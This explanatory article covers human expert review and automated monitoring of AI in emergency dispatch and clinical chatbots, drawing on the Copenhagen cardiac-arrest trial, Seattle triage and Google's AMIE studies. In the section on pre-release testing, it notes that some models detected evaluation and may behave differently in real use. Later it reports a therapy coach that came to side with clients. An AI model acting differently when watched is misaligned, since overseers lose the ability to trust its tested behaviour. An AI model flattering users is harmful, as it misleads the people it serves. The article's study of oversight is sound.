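# Expert Human Review of AI Systems in Emergency Response and Other Safety-Critical Work

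## What is expert review of an AI system, and what is it meant to catch?

In expert review of an AI system, people trained and experienced in the work check the system's outputs or actions during live use, with some power to correct what they find or have others correct it. Hospitals, fire departments and emergency call centres rely on this review where a wrong output could injure someone. AI is already common in emergency call centres. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals in which 42% of 911 centres, which take emergency calls in North America, were using, piloting or evaluating it. The respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, but some centres already use it in live medical emergencies.

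*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. In an invented call that follows the trial's procedure, a man rings because his wife has slid off a kitchen chair and will not wake. The dispatcher asks whether she is breathing, and he says, "Yes, sort of, she's snoring." Software transcribes the conversation, checks it against patterns from past calls, and displays an alert for possible cardiac arrest on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher can ignore the alert. If she heeds it, her instructions are to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately, on suspicion alone.

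A person whose heart has stopped may go on gasping or snoring for a while, which doctors call agonal breathing. A frightened relative easily mistakes this for a sign of life. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) lists agonal breathing and the caller's emotional state among the known influences on whether dispatchers recognise an arrest.

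The dispatcher in this call is a domain expert, meaning a person trained and experienced in the work the AI does or supports. She knows, for example, what agonal breathing sounds like. In other settings the domain expert might be a nurse, a physician or a fire officer. When the dispatcher weighs the alert against what she hears, she is doing expert review. If she dismisses the alert, she overrides the AI, which means that she rejects or replaces its output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. An oversight expert might know that the software performs poorly on a noisy line.

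Seattle uses AI advice for nearly the opposite purpose. Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has analysed the fire department's medical 911 calls and displayed a message when a caller seems suited to a nurse line in Texas rather than a prompt ambulance (Beekman, 2026, *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure*). The fire chief told the city council that the choice "still rests with the dispatcher" (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Formally, dispatchers have the same role in Copenhagen. But a mistaken alert there sends a doctor to somebody who didn't need one, while a mistaken message in Seattle, if the dispatcher accepts it, can leave a sick person waiting. A tired dispatcher who agrees with everything on the screen is therefore more dangerous in Seattle.

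Expert reviewers also have to consider that the software may be right, because looking only for reasons to reject its alerts can lead them to dismiss useful clues. Engadget's *AI helps Danish emergency dispatchers diagnose heart attacks* (2018) describes a call in which the dispatcher concluded that a man who had fallen off a roof had broken his back. Corti's software, which was still in training and gave no advice, picked up a faint rattling consistent with a patient trying to breathe with a stopped heart.

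Automated monitoring, in which software checks an AI system, is both the main alternative to expert review and its main companion. The Copenhagen and Seattle tools are not automated monitoring, because they check calls; they are the kind of AI system it would check. The simplest form is a fixed rule, such as one that blocks any nurse-line prompt when the transcript contains the words "not breathing". A statistical alarm might go off if the number of prompts doubled in a week. A more elaborate form has a second AI model read and grade the first one's outputs. How to balance automated monitoring against monitoring that people validate is still unsettled, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST.

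Both kinds of check differ from the testing that developers do before release. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why this testing cannot replace checks in live use. It happens mostly in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce all the ways people will use a system. The same input can produce different outputs at different times. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real work. Another difference is that testers usually have an answer key, whereas nobody on the line knows whether the woman's heart has stopped when the dispatcher sees the alert.

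### The task layer and the oversight layer

Expert review is part of what researchers call human oversight. The fullest recent account is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which was developed from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight is effective, on this account, to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Because oversight has to be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice a strange output does not count. An organisation has to give somebody the job, train them for it and fit it into the working day.

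The framework puts the work in a task layer and the checking in an oversight layer around it. In its radiology example, the task is to find acute bleeding on a CT scan of the head. The task layer contains that task, the AI tool that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, the radiologists or emergency clinicians who read its flags, and the hospital's protocols and computer systems. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits decisions, a clinical safety officer who looks for drift (a change in the AI's performance over time), the software that records diagnoses for audit, and the hours the hospital sets aside for oversight.

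The layers describe roles, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who reads a scan with the tool's help is doing the task, and is also providing oversight when they spot a false finding and remove it from the report. The Copenhagen dispatcher also does both, but under worse conditions, because she must judge the alert while questioning a frightened man.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further, by what the overseer looks at and what they can change:

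- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. The dispatcher's decision on the alert is an example.
- Systemic oversight deals with the behaviour of the whole arrangement over many cases, and can end in retraining the AI or redesigning the work around it.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order the retraining of a model is exercising it.

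Some problems are nearly invisible in real time. EMS1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026) describes a 2019 memo which warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race. The memo did not document any actual errors. But suppose the AI prompted dispatchers to send callers with a certain accent to the nurse line more often than others with the same complaint. A dispatcher hears one caller at a time, so each prompt might look reasonable. The pattern would appear only when somebody compared thousands of calls.

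Sharing information between the layers of review therefore matters. A 2020 plan for the Australian state of Victoria, Safer Care Victoria's *Saving CARDIAC ARREST patient lives with artificial intelligence*, would have let the call-taker accept or reject the AI's advice and recorded each choice. Rejecting an alert protects the caller on the line, and a log of rejected alerts can show a developer which kinds of call the software gets wrong.

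Gaube and colleagues name three aims for expert review, each more demanding than the last. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, if a caller switches to a language the software can't transcribe, the dispatcher continues without it, which she can do only if she has been following the call. Some systems have a built-in form of handover called escalation, in which a case passes to a person because the AI or a rule flags it as unsuitable for the AI to handle alone.

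Error detection is more demanding for the expert because the software is still running and its output looks normal. The expert must notice that the output is wrong and decide whether to override it. Synergy, the most ambitious aim, means correcting the AI where it errs and leaving it alone where it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. A dispatcher who ignores every alert can still manage a handover, but she gets no benefit from the software's good advice.

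Whether an expert can meet these aims depends on what the job allows. Faas and colleagues borrow a test from Sterz and colleagues, which says that an overseer is effective only with the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. The Seattle dispatchers can intervene, and Beekman reports that they face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. It is harder to give reviewers the knowledge they need. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the Copenhagen software did not explain how it reached its predictions, so a dispatcher had only the alert and what she heard on the call to go on.

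Reviewers also often have little time. Faas and colleagues asked domain experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests, and gave them 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshop involved no patients, but clinicians checking as many outputs in the same time would also have about 15 seconds for each. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

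### Errors that an expert may see and software may miss

Software can check every output consistently, at any hour. The reason to add an expert is to catch errors that don't show up in anything the software measures. Four kinds come up repeatedly, and the examples below are invented except where a source is named.

A plausible output can be wrong. An AI-written summary of the Copenhagen call might read "patient unconscious, breathing". The summary is fluent and matches what the husband said, so a program that compared it with the transcript would pass it, but a dispatcher who had heard the snoring would reject it.

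An output can also miss local context. A prompt to transfer a caller with a minor complaint to a nurse line may be sensible in a city where nurses can get an ambulance quickly. Beekman found that in Seattle, ambulances ordered through the nurse line are exempt from the usual time standards and can take hours. A dispatcher who knows this may decide not to transfer a borderline caller who is old and lives alone, although nothing the caller says sets the case apart.

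Expert review is also meant to catch correct answers to the wrong question. For example, a tool built to find bleeding on head scans may accurately report none in a patient whose weak arm and slurred speech come from a blocked artery, which the tool was never meant to detect. The output counts as a success on the tool's own task, but it takes a clinician to recognize that a patient without bleeding can still be having a stroke.

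Finally, an output can be accurate and still breach professional norms. For example, an AI drafting a note for a crew on its way to a kitchen fire might include the caller's psychiatric history because she mentioned it. The crew doesn't need that information, and an experienced dispatcher would leave it out.

Software could eventually catch any of these problems. Once a dispatcher has explained the snoring, an engineer can write a rule for it, and a second AI model can check a draft for private details. The expert's advantage is probably largest with errors that nobody has yet described. It also depends on what the expert sees. A reviewer who reads only the summary of the Copenhagen call is no better placed than the program.

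### Why most alerts about a rare event are false

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. Three measures describe how well a detector, human or machine, performs this task. Sensitivity is the share of real events that it detects. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct. The base rate is how common the event is among all cases, and it does not depend on the detector.

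Take an invented detector for cardiac arrest with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and run it on 10,000 calls with a base rate of 1%. (The real base rate in Copenhagen is lower still, under 1% of emergency calls according to *To explain or not to explain?*.)

| | Alert | No alert | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No cardiac arrest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
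| All calls | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 90 of the 100 arrests. It also raises false alerts on 5% of the other 9,900 calls, which is 495 calls. Only 90 of its 585 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 15%, even though most people would call the detector good.

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

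When the base rate is low, false alerts make up most of the denominator. Raising the specificity to 99% cuts them to 99, but they still outnumber the true alerts. Raising the base rate to 10% with the original detector has a larger effect, giving 900 true alerts and 450 false ones. A tool that performs well on a test set with many cardiac arrests can therefore give mostly false alerts on ordinary calls.

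Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The detector in the table is right on 9,495 of 10,000 calls, but a broken one that never raised an alert would be right on 9,900.

The table also shows that an expert who reviews only the alerts can raise the positive predictive value by removing false ones, but cannot catch the 10 arrests that produced no alert. Any true alert she wrongly dismisses lowers the sensitivity further. The Copenhagen dispatcher can still catch arrests that the system misses, because she is on the call whether or not an alert appears.

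Reviewers have their own sensitivity (the share of AI errors they catch) and specificity (the share of correct outputs they leave unchanged). Suppose an expert checks 10,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are wrong. She corrects 90 of the errors but mistakenly changes 5% of the 9,900 correct outputs, which introduces 495 new errors. The review is well worth doing if each new error wastes a few minutes and each correction saves a life, but it does more harm than good if the two kinds of error are equally serious. This calculation leaves out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which would reduce the number of errors she catches.

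Calculating any of these figures for a real service requires knowing what happened to the callers, including those who never triggered an alert. Seattle mostly lacks this information for its nurse line. At a council committee meeting covered in Westside Seattle's *Gun violence “crisis” prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant*, a presenter said of a diverted call, "It's gone". The city had no tracking data for an estimated 9,000 calls passed to the contractor, so it cannot count how many of those callers needed an ambulance after all.

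## When does the expert look, and what can they change?

Suppose an AI system in an emergency call centre wrongly classifies a man with chest pain as suitable for a nurse line. A dispatcher who must approve every transfer can refuse this one, and a dispatcher who is listening in can interrupt the call. Staff who see only the cases that the software marks as doubtful won't see his if it is unmarked. A nurse who audits transcripts may come across the case the following week, and an investigator will read it if the man collapses and somebody reports it. The nurse and the investigator might recognise a heart attack as well as the dispatchers would, but they see the case too late to help him.

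| Arrangement | What the expert sees | Time available | What they can change | What gets past by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off before action | A proposed output, ideally with the record behind it | As long as the case can wait | That output | Whatever the AI did before the approval step |
| Live supervision | The work as it happens | Seconds or minutes | The rest of the task | Errors that look harmless at the time |
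| Review of escalated cases | Cases that the AI or a rule picked out | Depends on what happens to the person meanwhile | The case from that point on | Cases that nothing flagged |
| Retrospective review | Finished cases, all or a sample | Days or weeks | Mostly future cases | Harm already done, and cases outside the sample |
| Incident investigation | The full record and the outcome | Weeks or months | Software, procedures, training | Errors that hurt nobody or that nobody reported |

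### Sign-off before action

Under sign-off, no AI output takes effect until an expert approves it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They used g-AMIE, a version of Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE that interviews patients but leaves diagnosis and treatment to a physician.

The physician takes no part in the interview. g-AMIE asks about the complaint and the patient's history, lists possible diagnoses, asks further questions to tell them apart, and then gives the patient a summary to correct. Before each reply goes out, a second program, the guardrail agent, checks it for individual medical advice, which means a diagnosis or recommendation specific to the patient. If it finds any, it tries up to three times to rewrite the reply. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE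 replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis.

After the interview, the software writes a note in a format that physicians use, with sections for what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The reviewing physician sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side, can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen and wanted it to include the full transcript so that they could check the AI's conclusions against what the patient had said.

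Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with a physician who had only a few years of independent practice. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to take a history by text chat, withhold advice, and write a note and a draft message. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview. Vedadi and colleagues told them to act as though they were responsible for the patient. A separate panel of physicians then rated the work before and after review.

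| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct (graded by software) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE did well, but the reviewers' contribution is harder to see. The panel judged that their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits to the human clinicians' diagnoses helped more often, in 12 scenarios for the physicians and 10 for the other group. The reviewers tended to improve g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations and to weaken its choice of tests. In 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, the panel thought that the reviewer had not edited the patient message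 appropriately.

Vedadi and colleagues point out that part of this could be regression towards the mean, since a change to an already good list of diagnoses is more likely to spoil it than improve it. Some edits also served purposes that the panel wasn't scoring, such as making the note shorter or suitable for billing. The reviewers also did useful work that doesn't show in the averages. They consistently corrected details that the software had made up, and they often added tests or a more urgent level of care. Still, the study doesn't support the assumption that an experienced physician's edits will make a good AI draft better.

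Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a full consultation by text in an earlier study. The saving in an ordinary clinic could be quite different, because the two times come from different studies and few physicians normally consult by typing. The reviewers found the editing mentally demanding. g-AMIE's notes were long, and reviewing them took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' notes.

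Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Google's parent company, warn against reading the results as a contest between AI and clinicians. The human groups had no training in this unusual way of working, and physicians in particular learn to connect taking a history with giving a diagnosis. One physician told a patient, before any reviewer had approved the plan, that he would order blood tests. The reviewers had no special training either. What counts as "advice" is also unclear. Three raters who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AI conversations agreed on only 80% of them, and in the main study a single rater judged each case.

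An AI that interviews the patient saves the physician a whole conversation, but one that only drafts text for the physician to sign off may save very little time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases at 4.86 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant their own usual standard. They noticed no significant time savings, because they were responsible for the content and still had to verify all of it.

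The way reviewers make corrections also affects how much effort they spend and whether they introduce errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts directly for others, and told the AI what to change for the rest. Much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and their patients' expectations, which requires a domain expert. Giving the AI instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors, so reviewers who use this method have to read the new draft as carefully as the old one.

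Sign-off covers only what reaches the approval step. g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for the scenarios, more than either human group did. For the signs it didn't ask about, a reviewer can at best notice the gap and request a follow-up. The summary can also contain errors. One g-AMIE note omitted a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, a mistake that is hard to spot without going back to the transcript.

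The other drawback is delay. A patient with a sore knee can wait for a physician to open the file, but a dispatcher can't hold back an ambulance until a supervisor has read a four-part note. Some g-AMIE reviewers felt this limit even in the simulation and asked for more choices than a message or a follow-up, including one to call an ambulance.

### Live supervision with a power to stop

Google next tried AMIE on real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 chats with patients of a Boston clinic, each held up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version of AMIE did tell patients what might be wrong with them, without prior approval. Instead, a hospital physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight.

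The supervisors' training gave them four grounds for stopping a chat: an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, serious distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm that the supervisor spotted, and the patient's request. After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same video call, answered concerns and corrected any mistakes. To check the supervision itself, the researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients until hospital staff had reviewed all the data, including the transcripts.

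No supervisor stopped a chat. Three times, a supervisor addressed the patient: once to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. This is encouraging, but the conversations were fairly low-risk because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded mental health complaints.

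A supervisor who is looking for danger can also miss an ordinary mistake. Brodeur and colleagues followed up 98 of the patients, and in 10 cases AMIE's list included neither the diagnosis that a panel settled on eight weeks later nor anything very close to it. None of those chats was stopped, and it is hard to see why a supervisor would have stopped one, since a plausible list with one diagnosis missing doesn't look dangerous while the patient is reading it.

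A physician who watches every chat must follow each one for as long as the patient types, and the supervisors said that older patients often needed a long time. Vedadi and colleagues describe a less strict approach, which the French health company Alan uses for its chatbot Mo. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. That may be soon enough for a question about a rash, but it would be too late to help the Copenhagen caller whose wife is gasping on the kitchen floor.

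Live supervisors may need more options than stopping the AI. In a worked example from air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues let the controller accept the AI's recommendation, modify it, override it, or check with a pilot or supervisor first. If the risk looks high, the controller can temporarily disable one AI function and return to manual procedures. A fallback is essential. A Boston patient whose chat was cut short would still have had an appointment, and many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system just good enough to land every aircraft. A call centre that lets dispatchers switch off an AI call-taker would need enough people to answer the phones.

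### Review of escalated cases

Experts spend less time on review if the software calls them in only when it detects a possible problem. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, does this with an AI coach that clients use between sessions. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) explain that one language model talks to the client while another checks each message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about the client's safety and suggests sources of help. If it is serious, the software pauses the chat, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist.

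The therapist can read the conversation, and they decide whether the client gets the coach back. They can also switch the coach off for one or all of their clients. This gives them a lot of authority over the case, but only once they see the alert. If they are with somebody else when it arrives, the client has to rely on the crisis line until the therapist sees it.

Some escalations can wait. In India, community health workers with a few weeks' training can ask questions of ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot. According to Vedadi and colleagues, questions it can't answer go to nurse-midwives, who vote on a consensus answer. The nurse-midwives see only those questions, so they don't see any wrong answers the chatbot gives. Similarly, if the second model doesn't recognise a Grow client's distress, the client carries on talking to the coach and the therapist gets no alert.

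### Review after the fact

Retrospective review can find some of these missed cases. Grow's coach held 352,649 conversations in about ten months. Software scores every conversation for qualities such as safety and empathy, and clinicians then read a small share of them. They prioritize safety alerts, sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and add a random sample of unflagged conversations.

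Scult and colleagues report that reviewers confirmed problems in flagged conversations at about four times the rate in unflagged ones. The flags are useful, but most of the problems could still be in unflagged conversations, and only the random sample could show that. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software flags a tenth of 350,000 conversations, and that 20% of the flagged ones and 5% of the rest are poor. Then 7,000 flagged conversations and 15,750 unflagged ones would be poor.

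Two findings by Grow's reviewers led to changes in the system. The first was that it unnecessarily sent people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources and interrupted their chats. A therapist who received one such alert might have thought the system was being cautious, but the reviewers had read enough conversations to see that the threshold was too low, and the company adjusted it. The reviewers also found that the coach sided with clients in their quarrels with other people. The longer a client's account stayed in the model's memory, the more its replies reflected the client's view, so Grow reduced the amount of earlier conversation available to the model. Scult and colleagues say that both changes worked, but they give no figures for the improvement, and three of the five authors are Grow employees.

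None of this helped the clients whose chats the reviewers had read. Retrospective review is therefore easiest to defend where a single error does little damage or can still be corrected, and where the AI already has a track record under closer checks. This last condition is the idea behind the staged reduction of review in Utah's AI prescribing pilot.

An incident investigation starts from a known bad outcome or near miss and works back, which requires a detailed record of events. In Gaube and colleagues' hypothetical air traffic example, the system logs every action by the controllers, including their conversations with pilots, and investigators can replay events. Investigators have more information and more time than any other reviewer. They also know the outcome, which can make an error look more obvious than it was to the controller.

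Without records, there is little to investigate. Seattle had no tracking data on diverted calls, so an investigator could start only from a complaint or a death that somebody had connected with the nurse line. Errors that hurt nobody are also easily lost, so in the air traffic example, AI errors are logged even when no safety incident follows.

### Who reviews, and on what terms?

The reviewers in these examples are mostly domain experts, who are good at judging single outputs but not necessarily at overseeing a system. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, many participants tried to mark every test themselves. One said the layout of the answers had pulled them back into old grading habits, and another thought overseeing would have been easier with more information about the AI. When the groups designed their own screens, two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual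 tests so that reviewers wouldn't feel obliged to judge each one. The workshops had only 12 participants, but a dispatcher told to "check the AI" might similarly start taking the call again from the beginning.

Oversight experts don't need to know the field. Someone who has never taken an emergency call could see that nurse-line prompts had doubled since a software update, but probably couldn't tell snoring from agonal breathing. A service therefore has good reason to employ both oversight experts and experts in emergency calls, provided each knows what the other is doing. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

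Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that training that exposes people to system errors can help them recognise such errors later. The Boston supervisors' training at least covered each stop criterion and its safety plan.

Reviewers must be able to change the outcome in practice. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a decision that the workplace ignores. An override available for only a split second is not much better. Reviewers who must write a report after every override, but not after an approval, may approve outputs they doubt. Employers can also undermine review with targets, for example by rewarding staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. A legal duty to have human oversight, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, does not by itself remove any of these obstacles.

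Reviewers can also have conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must check a hiring system for unfairness while picking the candidates who look best on paper. A dispatch manager with a target for reducing ambulance trips would face a similar conflict when reviewing nurse-line transfers.

Independence from the vendor is a related safeguard that varies across the examples. In Boston, the supervisors were physicians from the hospital, not from Google, though Google was a partner in the study. They never treated patients they had watched, and those who later rated the quality of the chats did not rate any they had supervised. Grow runs both the coach and its review process, which makes repairs easier but leaves the company to decide what counts as a problem. In the air traffic example, compliance staff are separate from operations and can demand evidence and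 suspend a system.

### How a finding reaches someone who can act on it

A physician who corrects a g-AMIE message protects one patient. If the error is likely to recur, someone also has to report it to the people who can change the software, who often work for an outside company rather than the hospital or call centre.

Gaube and colleagues describe one way a radiology department could respond to AI errors. The radiologist corrects the report and passes on the pattern of errors. A clinical safety officer looks for the same pattern in other cases, and a governance committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses and report the fault to the vendor. Only the last step depends on the vendor, so the hospital can protect patients while it waits for a repair.

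Grow's route is shorter because its clinicians and engineers meet to discuss what the reviewers have found. The route is longer in air traffic control, where supervisors report incidents to design, safety, management and legal teams, who inform the regulator if necessary. A software change often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers can use it.

Dispatchers then have to be told about the change. They learn from experience how far to trust an alert. If the vendor adjusts the threshold and nobody tells them, they will go on judging new alerts by what they learned from the old system.

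## What happened when emergency dispatchers were given AI alerts?

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* tested whether on-screen AI alerts helped Copenhagen's emergency dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019, giving dispatchers sixteen months to learn how far to trust the alerts. Speech recognition has improved so much since then that the software's accuracy figures are out of date, but the evidence on how dispatchers reacted to the alerts may be less dated.

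### The Copenhagen trial

The service takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year from an area with 1.8 million people. About 70% of its dispatchers are nurses and the rest are paramedics. All have six weeks' training, which covers how to prioritise calls and coach a caller through CPR, the chest compressions that keep some blood moving while the heart has stopped.

Every second, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said on the call so far. If the probability passed a preset threshold, the call counted as a suspected arrest. A random number generator had determined whether the dispatcher would see an alert, and she did in about half of these calls. In the others, the software hid the alert but recorded its time, so the dispatcher couldn't tell a hidden alert from no alert.

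The service received 226,130 calls in this period, but the software processed only 169,049 of them because the servers were too small. It flagged 5,847 as suspected arrests, of which the researchers randomised 5,242. They removed 4,588 of these, mostly because Denmark's cardiac arrest registry showed no arrest, but also for other reasons, such as someone having started CPR before calling. That left 654 confirmed arrests. Evaluators who didn't know which dispatchers had seen an alert reviewed these calls and noted whether and when the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

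| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15). If the alerts had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't rule out a small one, and a few points would matter for a condition this deadly.

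The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points. An improvement that large was impossible because dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests. Over the whole period, dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests among the calls that the software processed. The trial's figure is higher because the researchers analysed only arrests that the software had flagged, and those are often obvious to dispatchers too. The software probably also missed many of the arrests that dispatchers missed, so alerts could not have helped with those.

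The same dispatchers also handled both groups of calls. If the visible alerts taught them to listen for certain signs, they could have used that knowledge when an alert was hidden, which would have made the two groups look more alike.

### Why a more sensitive detector made so little difference

The software was better than the dispatchers at finding cardiac arrests, but it was also much more likely to raise a false alarm.

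| Across all processed calls | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software's specificity was about two points lower than the dispatchers', and because cardiac arrests made up only 0.7% of the calls, that gap meant thousands of additional false alarms. Copenhagen dispatchers were right more than half the time when they suspected an arrest, while fewer than one in five of the software's alerts were correct.

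Most of the correct alerts also came shortly before dispatchers would have recognised the arrest themselves. On average, dispatchers recognised it 20 seconds after a visible alert appeared and 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. This small difference suggests that dispatchers who saw an alert went on with their questions and waited for the answers.

An alert is most useful when the dispatcher would otherwise miss a cardiac arrest, but such alerts were rare. Dispatchers saw alerts on 2,581 calls, and in 22 of these (about 1 in 117) the researchers confirmed an arrest that the dispatcher never recognised. A dispatcher could work many shifts without seeing such an alert, and would see dozens of false alerts in the meantime.

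The researchers also calculated that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had obeyed every alert, including the hidden ones. The alert was hidden from dispatchers in 32 of these cases. In the other 22, the alert was displayed, but dispatchers overlooked or dismissed it.

If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would also have acted on 4,283 false ones. In 2,764 of those calls, the dispatcher sent a full cardiac arrest response anyway, so following the alert would have changed nothing. The other 1,519 calls would have led to additional full responses, each with an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each of the 54 extra arrests that would have been found. Emergency ambulance dispatches would have risen by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

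### Was it a mistake to ignore the alerts?

On accuracy alone, the dispatchers have a good defence. The positive predictive value of 17.8% covers all alerts, including those on calls where the dispatcher already suspected an arrest. What matters to a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert is how often it is right when she disagrees. The trial's figures allow a rough estimate. The contested calls were the 54 missed arrests and the 1,519 false alerts that got a lesser response, so the alert was right in 54 of 1,573, or about 3%. A dispatcher who trusted her own ears over the screen would have been right about 97% of the time. (This is only approximate, because the researchers excluded some real arrests from the 54, and an arrest can go unrecognised even though the patient gets a fast ambulance.)

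A 3% chance of cardiac arrest may still be worth acting on. If the dispatcher doesn't recognise an arrest, the caller may get no CPR instructions, and the patient can die before the ambulance arrives. If she wrongly suspects one, vehicles make an unnecessary journey. Obeying every alert is worthwhile if recognising one more arrest does more good than 28 unnecessary responses do harm. The trial can't settle this because it measured recognition, not survival, and didn't follow the patients who might have waited longer because a vehicle had gone to a false alarm.

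A service with spare vehicles would probably find this trade-off easy to accept. It would be much harder to accept in a district with only one physician-staffed vehicle, which could be on its way to someone who has fainted when another person goes into cardiac arrest. The 2.7% figure may also understate the strain on physicians, since it is based on ambulances and physicians presumably go to only some emergencies.

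The ratio of 28 to 1 does not include another benefit, faster recognition. If dispatchers had acted as soon as each alert appeared, they would have recognised the 296 arrests they did find about 20 seconds sooner. These patients would have got a full response anyway, so recognising their arrests sooner would have required no extra resources.

It seems unfair to call the dispatchers' decisions errors. Their instructions gave them a choice between ignoring the alert and sending everything at once, and nobody can weigh 28 vehicle journeys against a life while questioning a frightened caller. The service's medical leaders are better placed to decide whether a 3% chance justifies a full response, because they can do so in advance and write the answer into the protocol. They could also add a milder step, such as having dispatchers ask the caller to describe the patient's breathing again whenever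 an alert appears. That would take a few seconds and might have caught some of the 22 arrests, though the trial didn't test it.

The researchers thought they should have educated the dispatchers more to improve compliance, and they called for software with higher specificity. If dispatchers follow more alerts while most alerts are still false, the service gets more benefits but also more wasted journeys. Higher specificity improves the ratio of benefits to wasted journeys, and would also give dispatchers a better reason to follow the alerts.

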